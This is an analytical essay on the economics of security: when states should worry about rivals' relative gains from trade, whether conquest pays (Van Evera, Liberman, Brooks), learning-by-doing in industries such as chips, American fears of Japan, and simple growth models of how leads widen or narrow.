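His other objection was that economic conflict can make a rival more threatening. Suppose B has an income of 1,000 and spends 3 per cent of it on arms. If A refuses the agreement, which is worth 6 to B, it keeps 0.18 out of B's military budget. But if the refusal alarms B into spending 3.1 per cent, that budget grows by 1. A then faces a stronger rival and has also lost its own gain of 4 from the agreement.

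Liberman supported his case with studies of Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second. *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin, 2022) uses his figures for the first case. British-German trade nearly doubled between 1900 and the war, and grew by 10 per cent between 1912 and 1913, when Britain was already preparing to fight. The British government thought it gained substantially from this trade in absolute, if not relative, terms. It also had a military reason to continue, since British shipyards used German sheet metal and the army bought German khaki dye.

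Britain's trade with Germany shows that a government can know its rival is dangerous and still trade with it, but not that Britain was right to do so. Raw materials and food from British colonies, along with financing from London banks, supported the industrial growth that paid for Germany's navy.

The Japanese case fits less easily with Liberman's conclusion that relative gains mattered little. Between 1937 and 1940 Japan imported 90 per cent of the petroleum it used, and 66 per cent of those imports came from the United States. Washington tightened trade restrictions in stages and cut off the oil in the summer of 1941. Garfinkel and colleagues treat this as a case of a country ending trade with a dependent rival because it fears a future war. But the United States could have wanted to deny fuel to Japanese warships without caring which country gained more from trade overall. The embargo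 also illustrates Liberman's warning about economic conflict, because Japan attacked Pearl Harbor about four months later.

Liberman complained that earlier studies had failed to separate policies meant to protect a country's security from those meant to make it richer. The same problem makes his forecast hard to judge. The United States has since restricted sales of advanced chips to China on security grounds, so security fears have clearly hindered some cooperation. However, a ban on particular chips reflects a narrower concern than a general fear of China's gains from trade. Liberman's argument from multipolarity also applies less to China and the United States now that both are much stronger than most other powers.

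### When trade changes how much states arm

Morrow's example holds B's military share, m, fixed, but B may change it in response to trade. In the model of Garfinkel and colleagues, two countries trade in peace, knowing they may later come into conflict over part of their combined output. Each divides its present income between consumption, saving and arms. The smaller country gains more from trade relative to its size. It also puts a larger share of that gain into arms, because it has less output of its own to lose in a conflict and more of its rival's to win.

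Suppose a large country gains 1 from trade and a small one gains 5. If the small country spends 40 per cent of its gain on arms, it adds 2 to its forces. The large country cannot match that from a gain of 1, so it may be better off without the trade even though it remains richer and more powerful than the small one. These numbers are invented, but Garfinkel and colleagues show that the larger country will refuse to trade if the difference in size is great enough. Their numerical results suggest that it will refuse over a wider range of size differences when conflict is more likely.

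In this model, trade remains the best policy for both countries when they are similar in size, which supports Liberman's view that the most threatening pairs need not worry much about unequal gains. The model assumes that neither country can affect the chance of conflict. If refusing trade made war more likely, as Liberman feared, the larger country would have less reason to refuse.

Trade can also change the value of what the rivals are fighting over. Suppose A and B both claim a fertile valley. If opening their ports lets them sell grain abroad at a higher price, the valley becomes more valuable and both have more reason to arm. Garfinkel and Skaperdas found that the cost of this extra arming can exceed the ordinary gains from trade for one or both countries. If open ports instead bring in cheap foreign grain, the valley becomes less valuable and both can spend less on arms.

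The effect also depends on who trades with whom. If A buys grain from B, taking B's farmland would reduce B's harvest and raise the price A pays, so A has less reason to arm. But if A and B both sell grain to other countries, A can raise the price of its exports by taking B's land. *Trading with the Enemy* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) found that trade between rivals reduces arming when their resources are sufficiently similar. When their resources differ more, trade may lead one of them to arm more heavily.

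Garfinkel and Syropoulos also report that countries tend to spend more on their armed forces when trade with their rivals is more costly, and less when trade with their friends is more costly. This fits the theory that trade with a rival discourages arming. But good relations could also make trade cheaper and military spending lower, so the pattern does not prove that opening a market to a rival would shrink the rival's army.

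### When A cannot match

A country may be able to afford the same weapons as its rival and still get them too late. Suppose B can turn money into weapons in one year and A needs three. If both begin spending 0.6 a year on the same day, B will build a lead of 1.2 and keep it as long as they spend equally. B could use that lead to attack or to make demands. If B hides its new weapons, A will start spending later than B.

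A may also have too little money to match B's military spending. During the Second World War, Britain spent about half its national income on the war. If an agreement is worth 10 to B and 4 to A, and B spends half its gain on its forces, A cannot match that 5 even by spending its entire gain. A government that expects a war of this kind has much better reason to restrict trade in general than one facing a rival that spends 3 per cent of its income on arms.

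Sometimes the difficulty is technical. In 1946 Britain agreed to sell Rolls-Royce jet engines to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers copied one of them, the Nene, and used the copy to power the MiG-15 fighter, which entered the Korean War in November 1950. The United States had a comparable fighter, the F-86 Sabre, but Australia's squadron in Korea flew British Meteors, which the MiG outclassed, and it soon had to switch mainly to attacking ground targets. The price of the engines was a poor guide to their military value because the Soviet Union had bought a design it could copy.

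## Resources that help their owner take or hold more

Suppose B spends its income from trade on ten new warships and uses them to seize one of A's ports. If the port's shipyards can build another ten, B will find the next port easier to take. In *Causes of War*, Stephen Van Evera (1999) calls such resources cumulative and argues that war is more likely when states can conquer them.

Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, took the idea from Robert Dahl, who used it in *Who Governs?* (1961) to describe inequality in New Haven, Connecticut. Before 1840 a small group of old families had most of the city's wealth, education, social standing and public offices. Dahl called this cumulative inequality, because a person who was much better off in one resource was usually better off in almost all of them. Later, industrialists became rich without gaining the old families' social standing, and politicians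 from immigrant backgrounds won office because voters liked them. Dahl called the new inequalities dispersed, though some were still very large. In 1957 the fifty largest property owners, fewer than one in 1,600 taxpayers, held nearly a third of the assessed value of the city's property.

The pattern Dahl found in old New Haven is a correlation. A family could inherit both land and a good education without either producing the other. Van Evera's definition requires one resource to help its owner get another, and he cites an example from Dahl's other work. In a traditional rural society, a landlord can threaten to evict tenants who vote against him, and then use the political power he gains to protect or enlarge his estate. Land is less cumulative under a secret ballot, because the landlord can no longer tell how his tenants voted.

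### What a resource is worth to a conqueror

Van Evera measures a resource's cumulativity as its usefulness for taking or protecting other resources, minus the cost of extracting it, which includes policing and administering the territory. If the cost is greater than the usefulness, cumulativity is negative and the resource makes its owner weaker.

The same resource may be worth less to a conqueror than to its present owner. Van Evera calls this gap the transfer discount. Suppose A has a steelworks that adds $5 billion a year to its military strength, after all costs, and B captures it. With invented figures, B's gain depends on how A's people respond:

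| | No resistance | Strikes and sabotage | Guerrilla war |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Military value of B's output** | $5 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| **B's cost of policing** | none | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| **B's net gain** | $5 billion | $2 billion | −$2 billion |
| **Transfer discount** | none | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| **Change in B's strength relative to A's** | +$10 billion | +$7 billion | +$3 billion |

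Even if B faces a guerrilla war, it becomes stronger relative to A, because A has lost its $5 billion. But B would do better to blow up the steelworks and leave, which would cost A just as much and spare B the expense of policing. If A expects little resistance, it has a reason to destroy the steelworks before B arrives. Van Evera gives the scorched-earth policies of retreating armies and the Allied bombing of German and Japanese industry as examples of states destroying resources they could not control.

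The transfer discount is larger when the conquered people are determined and able to resist, when the conqueror's police are ineffective, and when extraction requires much local cooperation. Van Evera expects a conqueror to need less policing to extract Kuwait's oil than Vietnam's surplus crops. In rare cases, a conqueror may gain more than the owner loses. For example, he suggests Kashmir, which has a Muslim majority, would probably cost Pakistan less to administer than it costs India.

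Technology also changes what a resource is worth. Timber for masts and pitch for sealing hulls helped navies win wars in the age of sail, but steamships needed coal and places to load it. Early in the Cold War, the United States needed overseas air bases because its medium-range bombers could not otherwise reach the Soviet Union. Those bases became less valuable once the United States had intercontinental bombers and missiles.

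Some resources matter mainly because of what they would make possible several steps later. American planners worried that the Soviet Union could use bases in the Caribbean to stop reinforcements from reaching Western Europe. Stopping them would help the Soviet Union conquer Western Europe, and Western Europe's resources would then help it threaten North America. The bases were this dangerous only if every step worked, so doubt about any step should have reduced the fear.

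### Why each dispute matters more

A resource useful in war helps its owner take more only if conquest is feasible. If mountains and strong defences let both A and B hold what they have, ten more ships or another steelworks may not change who controls the next province, but if conquest is easy, even a small advantage may be enough to take it. Van Evera argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that easy conquest also makes war more likely in its own right, so cumulativity is not its only danger.

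Suppose A and B will contest a long series of provinces, one at a time, and each province is worth $10 billion to whoever gets it. If winning one province doesn't help a state win the next, each dispute is worth $10 billion. But suppose the winner of one dispute has a 70 per cent chance of winning the next, and the loser has a 30 per cent chance. A victory now is then worth $10 billion plus 40 per cent of whatever is at stake in the next dispute, and the next dispute has the same extra value. If V is the value of a province and c is the difference that winning one makes to the chance of winning the next, the total stake is

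V/(1 − c).

With c at 0.4, each dispute is worth about $16.7 billion. If the chances are 90 and 10 per cent, c is 0.8 and each dispute is worth $50 billion. The formula does not discount future gains, so the stakes would be smaller for an impatient government. It still shows how a poor border province can be worth a costly war if losing it makes further losses likely.

Van Evera concludes that highly cumulative resources make states fight harder to keep their own territory, expand more eagerly and go to greater lengths to block a rival's gains. He considers the danger greatest when such resources lie exposed near borders. America's missile submarines were a powerful resource during the Cold War, but no attacker could reach them, so they gave nobody a reason to seize territory.

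Germany and Japan are his main examples of how beliefs about cumulativity can lead to expansion. In the 1930s each feared that enemies could strangle its economy with a blockade, and sought an empire that would make it self-sufficient. The United States opposed them because it feared that controlling the resources of Western Europe and East Asia would make them strong enough to threaten America too.

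The same reasoning applies to gains from trade. In a note on the relative-gains debate, Van Evera wrote that concerns about such gains "arise only in a world of cumulative resources". If B cannot use its extra income to take or hold anything, A has little reason to count that income as a loss, and its security weight, w, should be close to zero. If conquest becomes harder, governments should therefore become more willing to trade with their rivals, even if the rivals still spend part of their gains on arms.

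But "only" is too strong, because B could buy missiles that threaten A's cities without becoming better at taking or holding territory. People may also dislike falling behind for reasons unrelated to conquest, as the American survey answers about Japan suggest.

### What Germany extracted from occupied Europe

Peter Liberman saw little need to restrict trade with rivals after the Cold War, but he found that conquest could be very profitable. *Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman 1996) examines Germany's occupations in both world wars, the Allied occupation of Germany's Ruhr region in the 1920s, the Japanese empire, and Soviet rule in Eastern Europe. He concluded that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate.

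His strongest evidence comes from the Second World War. Van Evera reports Liberman's estimates of what Germany extracted from six of its conquests in Western and Central Europe: France, the Netherlands, Belgium, Norway, Denmark and Bohemia-Moravia, the western part of Czechoslovakia. From each country's surrender to March 1944, Germany's extraction averaged 33 per cent of prewar gross national product (GNP), after subtracting the costs of occupation. The rate ranged from 44 per cent in the Netherlands and Belgium to 19 per cent in Denmark.

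Between 1940 and 1943 Germany mobilised an average of 52 per cent of its own prewar GNP for the war, and Britain mobilised 50 per cent. By this rough comparison, Germany got about 63 per cent as much from an occupied economy as from a German economy of the same size, a transfer discount of about 37 per cent. Even after this large discount, what Germany got was worth far more than an ordinary peacetime military budget.

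Germany also took resources that it could use directly. Three of the ten armoured divisions that led its invasion of France in 1940 had vehicles from Czechoslovakia, and more than seven million foreign workers contributed to German production during the war.

Germany extracted so much partly because French governments financed payments to it, which spared it from seizing everything factory by factory. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* describes these payments as one of the largest recorded international transfers and estimates that they required French people to cut their consumption by 16 per cent for twenty years. Because the French administration cooperated, German officials did not have to collect every tax themselves, which made the transfer discount smaller.

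### Which conquests count

Germany's success may not show how other countries would respond to occupation. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, pointed out that Liberman studied only countries that an invader had conquered firmly enough to begin extracting resources. A population that fights hard against an invasion is likely to resist occupation too, but Liberman's sample excludes it if it defeats the invader. Germany conquered France in six weeks but never conquered Britain, which Brooks suspects would have been much harder to exploit than France was.

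Two of the occupations Liberman studied, Belgium in the First World War and the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, failed to pay at first or at all. He attributed both failures to a lack of ruthlessness. His explanation is plausible, but a researcher who knows whether an occupation paid may judge its ruthlessness by that result. A better test would measure repression separately from the income it produced.

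Brooks found the Soviet case least convincing. He accepted that the Soviet Union took substantial resources from East Germany right after the Second World War, but thought its failure to get much from its other new allies largely offset this gain. He cited an estimate from RAND, an American research institute, that the whole Soviet empire cost as much as 3 per cent of Soviet GNP in 1980. Eastern Europe accounted for 64 per cent of that, or about 1.9 per cent of GNP. A 1988 report put the annual subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion, a figure that shocked the Soviet premier.

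Liberman answered this kind of objection by arguing that the Soviet empire did not run at a loss, because East European governments spent more on defence than they received in Soviet subsidies. But this spending helped the Soviet Union only if their troops would have fought for it. Brooks doubted that Czechoslovak and Hungarian soldiers were reliable after the Soviet invasions of their countries, or Polish soldiers after martial law.

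Liberman's accounts also leave out the costs of conquering a territory and of other states' responses. He excluded them because he wanted to know whether an occupied economy could yield a surplus, and he accepted that conquest usually did not pay once they were included. *Vassals can be good for you*, a review of his book in Times Higher Education, pointed out how large these costs could be. Japan's expansion led to war with the far stronger United States, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe led to the creation of NATO and a costly arms race.

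Van Evera's concept has to include other states' responses. If capturing a steelworks brings B $2 billion a year but causes two neighbours to spend another $3 billion a year on forces to stop B, B may be less able to take anything else. Germany's extraction shows that an industrial region can greatly strengthen its conqueror, but Germany still lost to the coalition its conquests helped create.

### Seven reasons for falling cumulativity

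Van Evera gives seven reasons why conquered resources have become less cumulative, including the spread of nuclear weapons among great powers. A state that can survive an attack and then destroy the attacker gains little protection from another province and loses little by giving one up. Its missiles can also cross continents, so it has less need for foreign bases or land that would slow an invader.

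This argument applies best to a nuclear power's survival. Such a state may still lose a distant possession, because threatening nuclear war over it would not be credible. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 even though Britain had nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons also do little to protect countries that have neither the weapons nor an ally willing to use them on their behalf.

Another reason is that industrial economies can adapt more easily when imports stop. Their firms can often find substitutes or other suppliers, and their governments can redirect production in an emergency. Germany and Japan feared blockade enough to seek empires, but Van Evera thinks a modern state needs to control less territory to keep its economy running.

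He also expects occupation to become more expensive. Nationalism, which spread with literacy, gives conquered people a stronger reason to resist, and cheap small arms and land mines make guerrilla war more effective. Human rights norms discourage many governments from using the brutality that helped Germany control occupied Europe. These changes reduce what a conqueror can extract and raise the cost of policing, which increases the transfer discount.

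A modern conqueror will also find it harder to use captured people as soldiers. Slaves could row ancient warships, and eighteenth-century rulers could hire mercenaries who had no loyalty to them. But modern armoured warfare relies on soldiers to act on their own initiative, so unwilling recruits are much less useful.

Better communications help threatened countries form alliances against an aggressor. Van Evera contrasts this with the expansion of Rome, whose victims failed to combine against it. More recently, Finland and Sweden responded to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine by joining NATO, and Finland's entry more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia.

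The remaining reason is the growth of economies based on knowledge, which matters most for judging whether an invader today could repeat Germany's success.

Van Evera also identifies two changes that work in the opposite direction. More people live in cities, where a conqueror can suppress guerrillas more easily than in the countryside. Nuclear weapons may make a reputation for carrying out threats more valuable, because the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends heavily on which side seems more willing to fight. But he says most evidence suggests that states gain little credibility by using force. A government would therefore be unwise to fight over a worthless province just to make its later threats more believable.

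### Occupying a knowledge economy

Van Evera argues that a conqueror cannot control a modern economy without ruining what makes it productive. Engineers and scientists need computers, foreign publications and contact with colleagues abroad. People can also use these to organise resistance, so an occupier will want to restrict them. A steelworks can keep operating under those restrictions, but a software company would struggle. Van Evera thinks the Soviet Union's own limits on information put it at a growing disadvantage to the West in the 1980s and helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev to introduce reforms.

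Liberman argued, by contrast, that information technology helps an occupier keep control. An occupier can watch people with cameras, miniature microphones and computer databases, and use modern transport to send police quickly to wherever resistance begins. He also argued that few people in advanced economies can grow their own food, so they depend more on wages and an occupier can make them choose between working and starving.

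Brooks thought Liberman had the better argument about resistance, but still expected knowledge economies to be less profitable to conquer, because a worker who obeys every order may produce few new ideas. Many companies had tried to encourage innovation by supervising employees less closely, and an occupier would probably supervise workers more closely.

New ideas also need investors. An invader has difficulty convincing them that it won't confiscate a successful business, since no election or local institution restrains it. People will therefore risk less money on new products. The invader could invest its own money, but it would then have less to spend at home, and foreign lenders might charge it high interest rates. Brooks expected these losses to grow over time as less innovation took place.

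The invader could not recover much by taking equipment home either, because many machines in advanced factories are of little use without the workers trained to operate them. Some of the most valuable people may also leave before the invasion, but Brooks gave this little weight because a fast invader could close the borders.

The globalisation of production also makes it harder to gain from conquest. Brooks pointed to the spread of production across countries, the growing importance of alliances between firms, and easier foreign investment. Suppose a company designs a product in A, makes its parts in six other countries and assembles it in B. If B conquers A, it gets the designers but not the factories that make the parts. By 1992, worldwide sales associated with multinational companies' international production were about $7 trillion, compared with $3 trillion in trade between unrelated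 firms.

Brooks argued that these changes had together significantly reduced the benefits of conquest, though only in the most advanced countries, without claiming that any one of them was decisive. His case is largely deductive, because no recent invader had occupied such an economy for long enough to test it. I find his reasoning more persuasive than Liberman's evidence for a country whose wealth depends on continued invention, but Liberman's evidence is better for one whose wealth comes from mines or heavy industry.

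Neither argument has much bearing on knowledge that an enemy can copy. The Soviet Union built the British Nene jet engine without occupying Britain, and a thief could use a copied AI model without capturing the people who trained it. Copying also leaves the original with its owner, so the thief gains strength without directly reducing the victim's.

### Do governments overestimate cumulativity?

If most resources have become less cumulative, governments that still fight over them may be making a mistake. Van Evera believes that governments usually overestimate cumulativity and that this error has caused avoidable conflicts. His main examples come from American policy during the Cold War.

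NSC 68, a major American policy paper from 1950, warned that any substantial expansion of Soviet control might leave no coalition strong enough to resist the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower later defended American involvement in Indochina partly by citing its tin and tungsten. Supporters of the domino theory feared that if one poor country became communist, its neighbours would follow. George Kennan, who ran the State Department's policy planning, favoured more restraint, partly because he thought a conqueror would struggle to control distant territory.

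Communists took power in South Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos in 1975, but not in Thailand, Malaysia or Indonesia. This suggests that events in neighbouring countries were connected to some degree, but that the strongest version of the domino theory was wrong. It does not show whether communists would have taken power in more countries if the United States had never fought in Vietnam.

Van Evera thinks governments are sometimes right about how cumulative a resource is. He accepts that the industrial regions of the mid-twentieth century were highly cumulative, as Germany's extraction showed. It is harder to know whether the same is true of other resources or periods. He notes that scholars had paid little attention to the question and that the answers were uncertain. He used case studies to test three of the five main hypotheses in *Causes of War*, but he did not test the one about cumulative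 resources. His examples make overestimation plausible but do not establish how often it happens.

A false belief can be as dangerous as a correct one. If A wrongly thinks that losing one province will lead to losing the next three, it will defend that province as though all four were at stake, and may even start a preventive war to keep B from becoming stronger. B will see A as aggressive and may arm in response, whether or not the province has any military value.

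### A fortress does not grow

If B has a fortress at the entrance to a valley, the fortress is cumulative because it protects the farms behind it and gives B a safe base for attacks. But it does not make B's economy grow faster. If A can build an equally strong fortress at the other end of the valley, it can offset B's advantage without having to build a larger one every year.

Conquest can produce rapid growth for a time. If each province that B captures supplies enough troops to take another, B's territory might double and then double again. This growth stops when B's neighbours become strong enough to resist or when no territory remains, whereas a compounding gain, such as B's faster crop breeding, does not depend on conquest.

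Some resources have both properties. A research laboratory might design weapons that help its owner take territory and also discover methods that speed up later research. If B captured the laboratory from A, it could use any finished weapon designs at once. But its later research would speed up only if the scientists kept doing good work under occupation, which Brooks's argument gives B reason to doubt.

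## Gains that raise later growth

If A and B will compete again, A may have more reason to worry about what B's gain lets it do next year than about the size of the gain today. John Matthews based a theory on this point in *Current Gains and Future Outcomes*, a 1996 article in *International Security*. He argued that states should care about relative gains when today's gap changes the odds in later rounds.

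A gap in gains affects later rounds only if B's advantage lasts until the next round, improves B's prospects in that round, and can't easily be cancelled by A in the meantime. Suppose B gains 10 and A gains 4 in each of five rounds. B is then 30 ahead, but if the sixth round is again worth 10 to B and 4 to A, the earlier rounds haven't affected it. A would be worse off in the sixth round if B had spent its gains on a better factory and taken A's customers.

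This condition can hold without any threat of conquest, unlike Van Evera's idea of a resource that helps its owner protect or acquire others. Suppose an aircraft maker in A and another in B compete for a series of orders, each worth $10 billion in profit. The earlier formula for a series of disputed provinces also works for these orders, but it needs a discount factor, δ, and a term for the growth of the market. The total stake in an order worth V is

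V/(1 − δc(1 + g)),

where c again measures how far winning once improves the chance of winning the next time, and g is the growth in the value of the orders from one round to the next. With a c of 0.8 and a δ of 0.855, each order is worth about $32 billion in a steady market, and about $56 billion if orders grow by 20 per cent a round. If winning brings no later advantage, c is zero and the stake is $10 billion however fast the market grows.

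### How one sale can make the next one cheaper

An industry has increasing returns when doubling all its inputs more than doubles its output. A car maker needs about the same body presses and design office to make 50,000 cars a year as to make 100,000, so each car costs less at the larger volume. If B's lower costs come only from the size of its plant, A can match them by building an equally large plant.

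In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this learning by doing. The saving depends on a firm's total past output, so a new competitor cannot buy it all at once.

Suppose a chip costs $100 to make when a firm has made 1,000 of them, and 20 per cent less after every doubling. A's firm has made 8,000 chips and B's has made 32,000. Customers now want another 64,000:

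| | Today | Each firm sells 32,000 more | B's firm sells all 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's cost per chip** | $51.20 | $30.50 | $51.20 |
| **B's cost per chip** | $32.80 | $26.20 | $23.00 |
| **How much more A's chip costs** | 56% | 16% | 123% |

If the firms share the new orders, A's firm catches up, because it has made fewer chips and so doubles its total output sooner. B's advantage grows only if its lower price wins over the customers. In that case, Morrow's argument that A can match B's spending is weaker, because delay makes matching more expensive. A's firm has made 24,000 fewer chips than B's today, and the gap will be 88,000 after B's firm sells the next 64,000.

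A government can break this cycle by reserving its home market for its own firm. *Mercantile Realism and Japanese Foreign Policy* (Heginbotham and Samuels, 1996) describes how Japan restricted imports and foreign investment after the Second World War while its own firms had access to the American market. When the American chip maker Texas Instruments was trying to enter Japan in 1966, Japanese officials warned that continued pressure from Washington could harm relations. Such protection gives domestic firms sales to learn from, though their customers pay more in the meantime.

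Some of what a firm learns from production also reaches its rivals. In a 1994 study of memory chips, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that costs fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of output. Firms learned about a third as much from a chip made by another firm, whether foreign or domestic, as from one of their own. Experience with one generation of chips was usually little help with the next, so a firm with a large lead could have to win it again a few years later.

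Trade can also move a country out of the industries in which it would have learned most. In the earlier example, B's workers left their vineyards to make machinery, which B exchanged for A's wine. If people learn more from making machinery than from making wine, the agreement may speed up B's growth and slow A's. Suppose it raises A's income by 1 per cent at once but lowers its growth from 2 per cent a year to 1.9 per cent. After about ten years, A will be poorer than it would have been without the agreement. A might reject the agreement because of this absolute loss, even if it cared nothing about B's gains. But A may lose less than this suggests, because B's progress should make the machinery A buys cheaper.

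### American fears of Japan

In *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, Borrus and Zysman (1991) warned that failing technological leadership would soon undermine American power. In *Economics and Security in Statecraft and Scholarship*, Mastanduno (1998) reports that in 1989 a majority of Americans considered Japan's growing economic power a greater threat to their security than the Soviet military. Yet the American share of world output had been roughly stable for two decades. It had fallen from 45 per cent in the late 1940s to 25 per cent by the late 1960s, while war-damaged economies were recovering.

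Japan is a useful test because it was an American ally. In Gowa's theory, the United States should have welcomed an ally's gains, especially while it still faced the Soviet Union. If the United States resisted them anyway, it must have had another concern, such as Japan's later growth. In *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), Mastanduno looked at American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television.

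The fighter was the FSX, which American and Japanese companies were to develop together from the American F-16. Critics in Washington feared that the project would teach Japanese firms skills they could later use to build airliners. The State and Defense Departments had negotiated the agreement without the government's economic agencies. In 1989 the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative forced them to reopen it, which Mastanduno says did considerable diplomatic harm. If officials had mainly feared Japan's armed forces, the Defense Department would probably have led the opposition.

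The United States threatened Japan with sanctions over satellites under Super 301, a provision of its 1988 trade act that allowed it to single out countries for unfair trade practices. Japan's government had been buying satellites from Japanese firms, and the orders gave those firms a chance to learn. The two governments settled the dispute in June 1990 with an understanding on how Japan would develop and buy satellites (Sato, Kosuge and van Fenema, 1999). The United States imposed no sanctions, and Japan largely kept to the terms even though they were not legally binding.

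High-definition television caused as much alarm but drew a weaker response. Researchers at NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, had been working on it since the 1960s. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, many industry experts urged the United States in 1989 to match Japanese and European efforts. The Economic Policy Institute (1989), another American think tank, described the Defense Department's attempts to stop the loss of civilian manufacturing in high-definition television and semiconductors. But according to Cato, the Bush administration chose to rely on the market.

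These cases show that a fear of falling behind in technology could affect policy towards an ally but did not always do so. They are weaker evidence on whether officials cared about relative gains, because American firms would have wanted more of the work on the FSX and more satellite orders even if Japan's later growth had not worried anyone. This is Liberman's objection that studies of relative gains confuse security with prosperity. The FSX dispute is somewhat better evidence, because the United States was willing to damage relations with an ally to change an agreement it had already made.

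Japan's own behaviour fits the theory better. Heginbotham and Samuels found that Japan was much more sensitive to relative gains in dealings with the United States and Western Europe than with China. If military fear had driven this concern, Japan would have been more sensitive with China, its most important potential military challenger, than with the United States, its main ally. Yet Japan became China's largest supplier of aid and its largest trading partner apart from Hong Kong. Heginbotham and Samuels attribute Japan's greater sensitivity towards the West to the priority its leaders gave technology and industry. American firms competed with Japan's most advanced industries, which few Chinese firms could then do.

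### What became of the Japanese lead

Mastanduno writes that by the late 1990s Japan seemed unable to escape recession and its most powerful firms unable to compete with American ones at the technological frontier. Japanese firms' share of world semiconductor sales fell from about half in 1988 to about a tenth by 2019. Samsung, a South Korean company that had entered the memory chip business later, overtook them in the early 1990s.

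Japan had built its high-definition television system around analogue broadcasting. An American company proposed a fully digital system in 1990, and the United States adopted a digital standard in 1996. Much of Japan's experience was of little use in the new technology, and Japan ended its analogue high-definition broadcasts in 2007. The FSX became the F-2 fighter, and Japan built fewer than a hundred of them. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the F-2's main Japanese contractor, tried to build a passenger jet but cancelled the project in 2023 without delivering one.

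American pressure may have helped to prevent a lasting Japanese lead in satellites, and a 1986 agreement on semiconductors may have slowed Japan's chip makers. But American pressure is a poor explanation for television, where Washington did much less and Japan still gained little from its early start. Japan's financial crash also hurt its firms for reasons unrelated to increasing returns. The safest conclusion is that learning gave Japanese firms real advantages, but Americans overestimated how long these would last.

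Washington's policy changed as the fear faded. In 1996 President Clinton played down trade disputes with Japan to concentrate on the military alliance. Mastanduno attributes the change partly to America's stronger economic position and partly to new dangers in Asia, including North Korea's nuclear programme and China's threats against Taiwan.

### One-time gains and faster growth

Taylor (1994) distinguishes one-time from continuing gains in the title of his paper, *"Once-off" and Continuing Gains from Trade*. According to *The Dynamic Effects of Trade*, published by the United States International Trade Commission (USITC), freer trade could in theory change an economy's long-run growth rate, which would eventually have much larger effects than the ordinary gains from trade.

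Suppose B can sign one of two agreements. The first would raise its income by 5 per cent once and leave its growth at 2 per cent a year, while the second would raise its growth to 2.5 per cent. The second overtakes the first when

1.025^t = 1.05 × 1.02^t,

which happens after about ten years. After 25 years, faster growth has made B's income 13 per cent higher than it would have been with neither agreement, and after 50 years about 28 per cent higher.

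A's discount factor, δ, determines which agreement is worse for it. If the harm to A each year is a fixed share of B's extra income, the one-time gain does its full harm from the first year, while the faster growth does none until later. Over all future years, the discounted harm from faster growth is greater if δ is above about 0.89, and more than three times as great if δ is 0.95. For a government with the δ of 0.855 used in earlier examples, the one-time gain is worse.

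This calculation assumes that B's growth stays higher forever, but many improvements raise growth only for a while. A new railway may speed up growth for ten years as farms and factories spread along the line, after which the economy is larger but grows at its old rate. During those ten years, A would have difficulty telling whether the rise in B's growth was temporary or permanent.

### When a lead widens

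A's lead over B may widen even if both countries grow in the same way. Let A and B now stand for the two countries' capabilities, and suppose A's capability grows according to

dA/dt = cA^φ.

The left side is the rate at which capability increases. The constant c now sets the overall speed, and φ measures how strongly existing capability helps to produce more. If φ is zero, a country adds the same amount each year whatever it already has. If φ is 1, a country with twice the capability adds twice as much, so percentage growth is constant. If φ is 2, a country with twice the capability adds four times as much.

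Suppose B's capability follows the same equation from a lower start. Dividing each country's growth by its capability gives percentage growth rates of cA^(φ−1) for A and cB^(φ−1) for B. When φ is below 1, A grows more slowly than B in percentage terms, so the ratio of A to B shrinks towards 1. When φ is 1, both grow at the same percentage rate and the ratio stays constant. When φ is above 1, A grows faster in percentage terms and the ratio rises.

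For a starting level A₀, the solutions are:

- φ = 1/2: A = (√A₀ + ct/2)²
- φ = 1: A = A₀e^(ct)
- φ = 2: A = 1/(1/A₀ − ct)

With c equal to 1 and starting values of 1 for A and 0.9 for B, the ratio begins at 1.11 and the absolute gap at 0.1. The lead then develops as follows:

| φ | Time | A | B | Ratio | Absolute gap | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1/2** | 10 | 36 | 35.4 | 1.02 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
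| **1** | 10 | 22,026 | 19,824 | 1.11 | 2,203 | 0.11 |
| **2** | 0.9 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 0.11 |
| **2** | 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 | 12 | 92 | 0.11 |

The last column shows how long B takes to reach A's current level. This time doesn't change while φ stays the same, because B follows A's path with a fixed delay. When φ is 2, A's capability goes from about 1.1 to 12 times B's, but B is no further behind in time than at the start.

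The absolute gap can also grow while the ratio shrinks. When φ is 1/2, the gap becomes six times as large by time 10, although A's lead has fallen from 11 per cent to 2 per cent. Officials in A could accurately report either that their country was pulling away or that B was catching up, depending on which measure they used.

The best measure of A's lead depends on what A could do with it. If A and B each build warships in proportion to their capability and will fight for control of a strait, the ratio of their fleet sizes is a reasonable guide to who would win. If A wants to match B's fleet and still have 20 ships to blockade a distant port, it needs an absolute gap of 20 ships. If A has to finish fortifying the strait before B can challenge it, the lead in time matters most, and a six-month lead is no use if the fortifications take a year.

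### When the follower learns from the leader

So far B has had to make all its progress alone. It can also learn from A through publication, trade, copying, hiring or theft. Economists call the progress that reaches others in this way a spillover. Suppose it adds an amount proportional to the gap between the two countries:

dB/dt = cB^φ + s(A − B).

A higher s means that more of A's progress reaches B. If φ is 1, A's percentage growth is c, and B's is c plus s(A − B)/B. Writing x for B's capability as a fraction of A's, we get

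dx/dt = s(1 − x).

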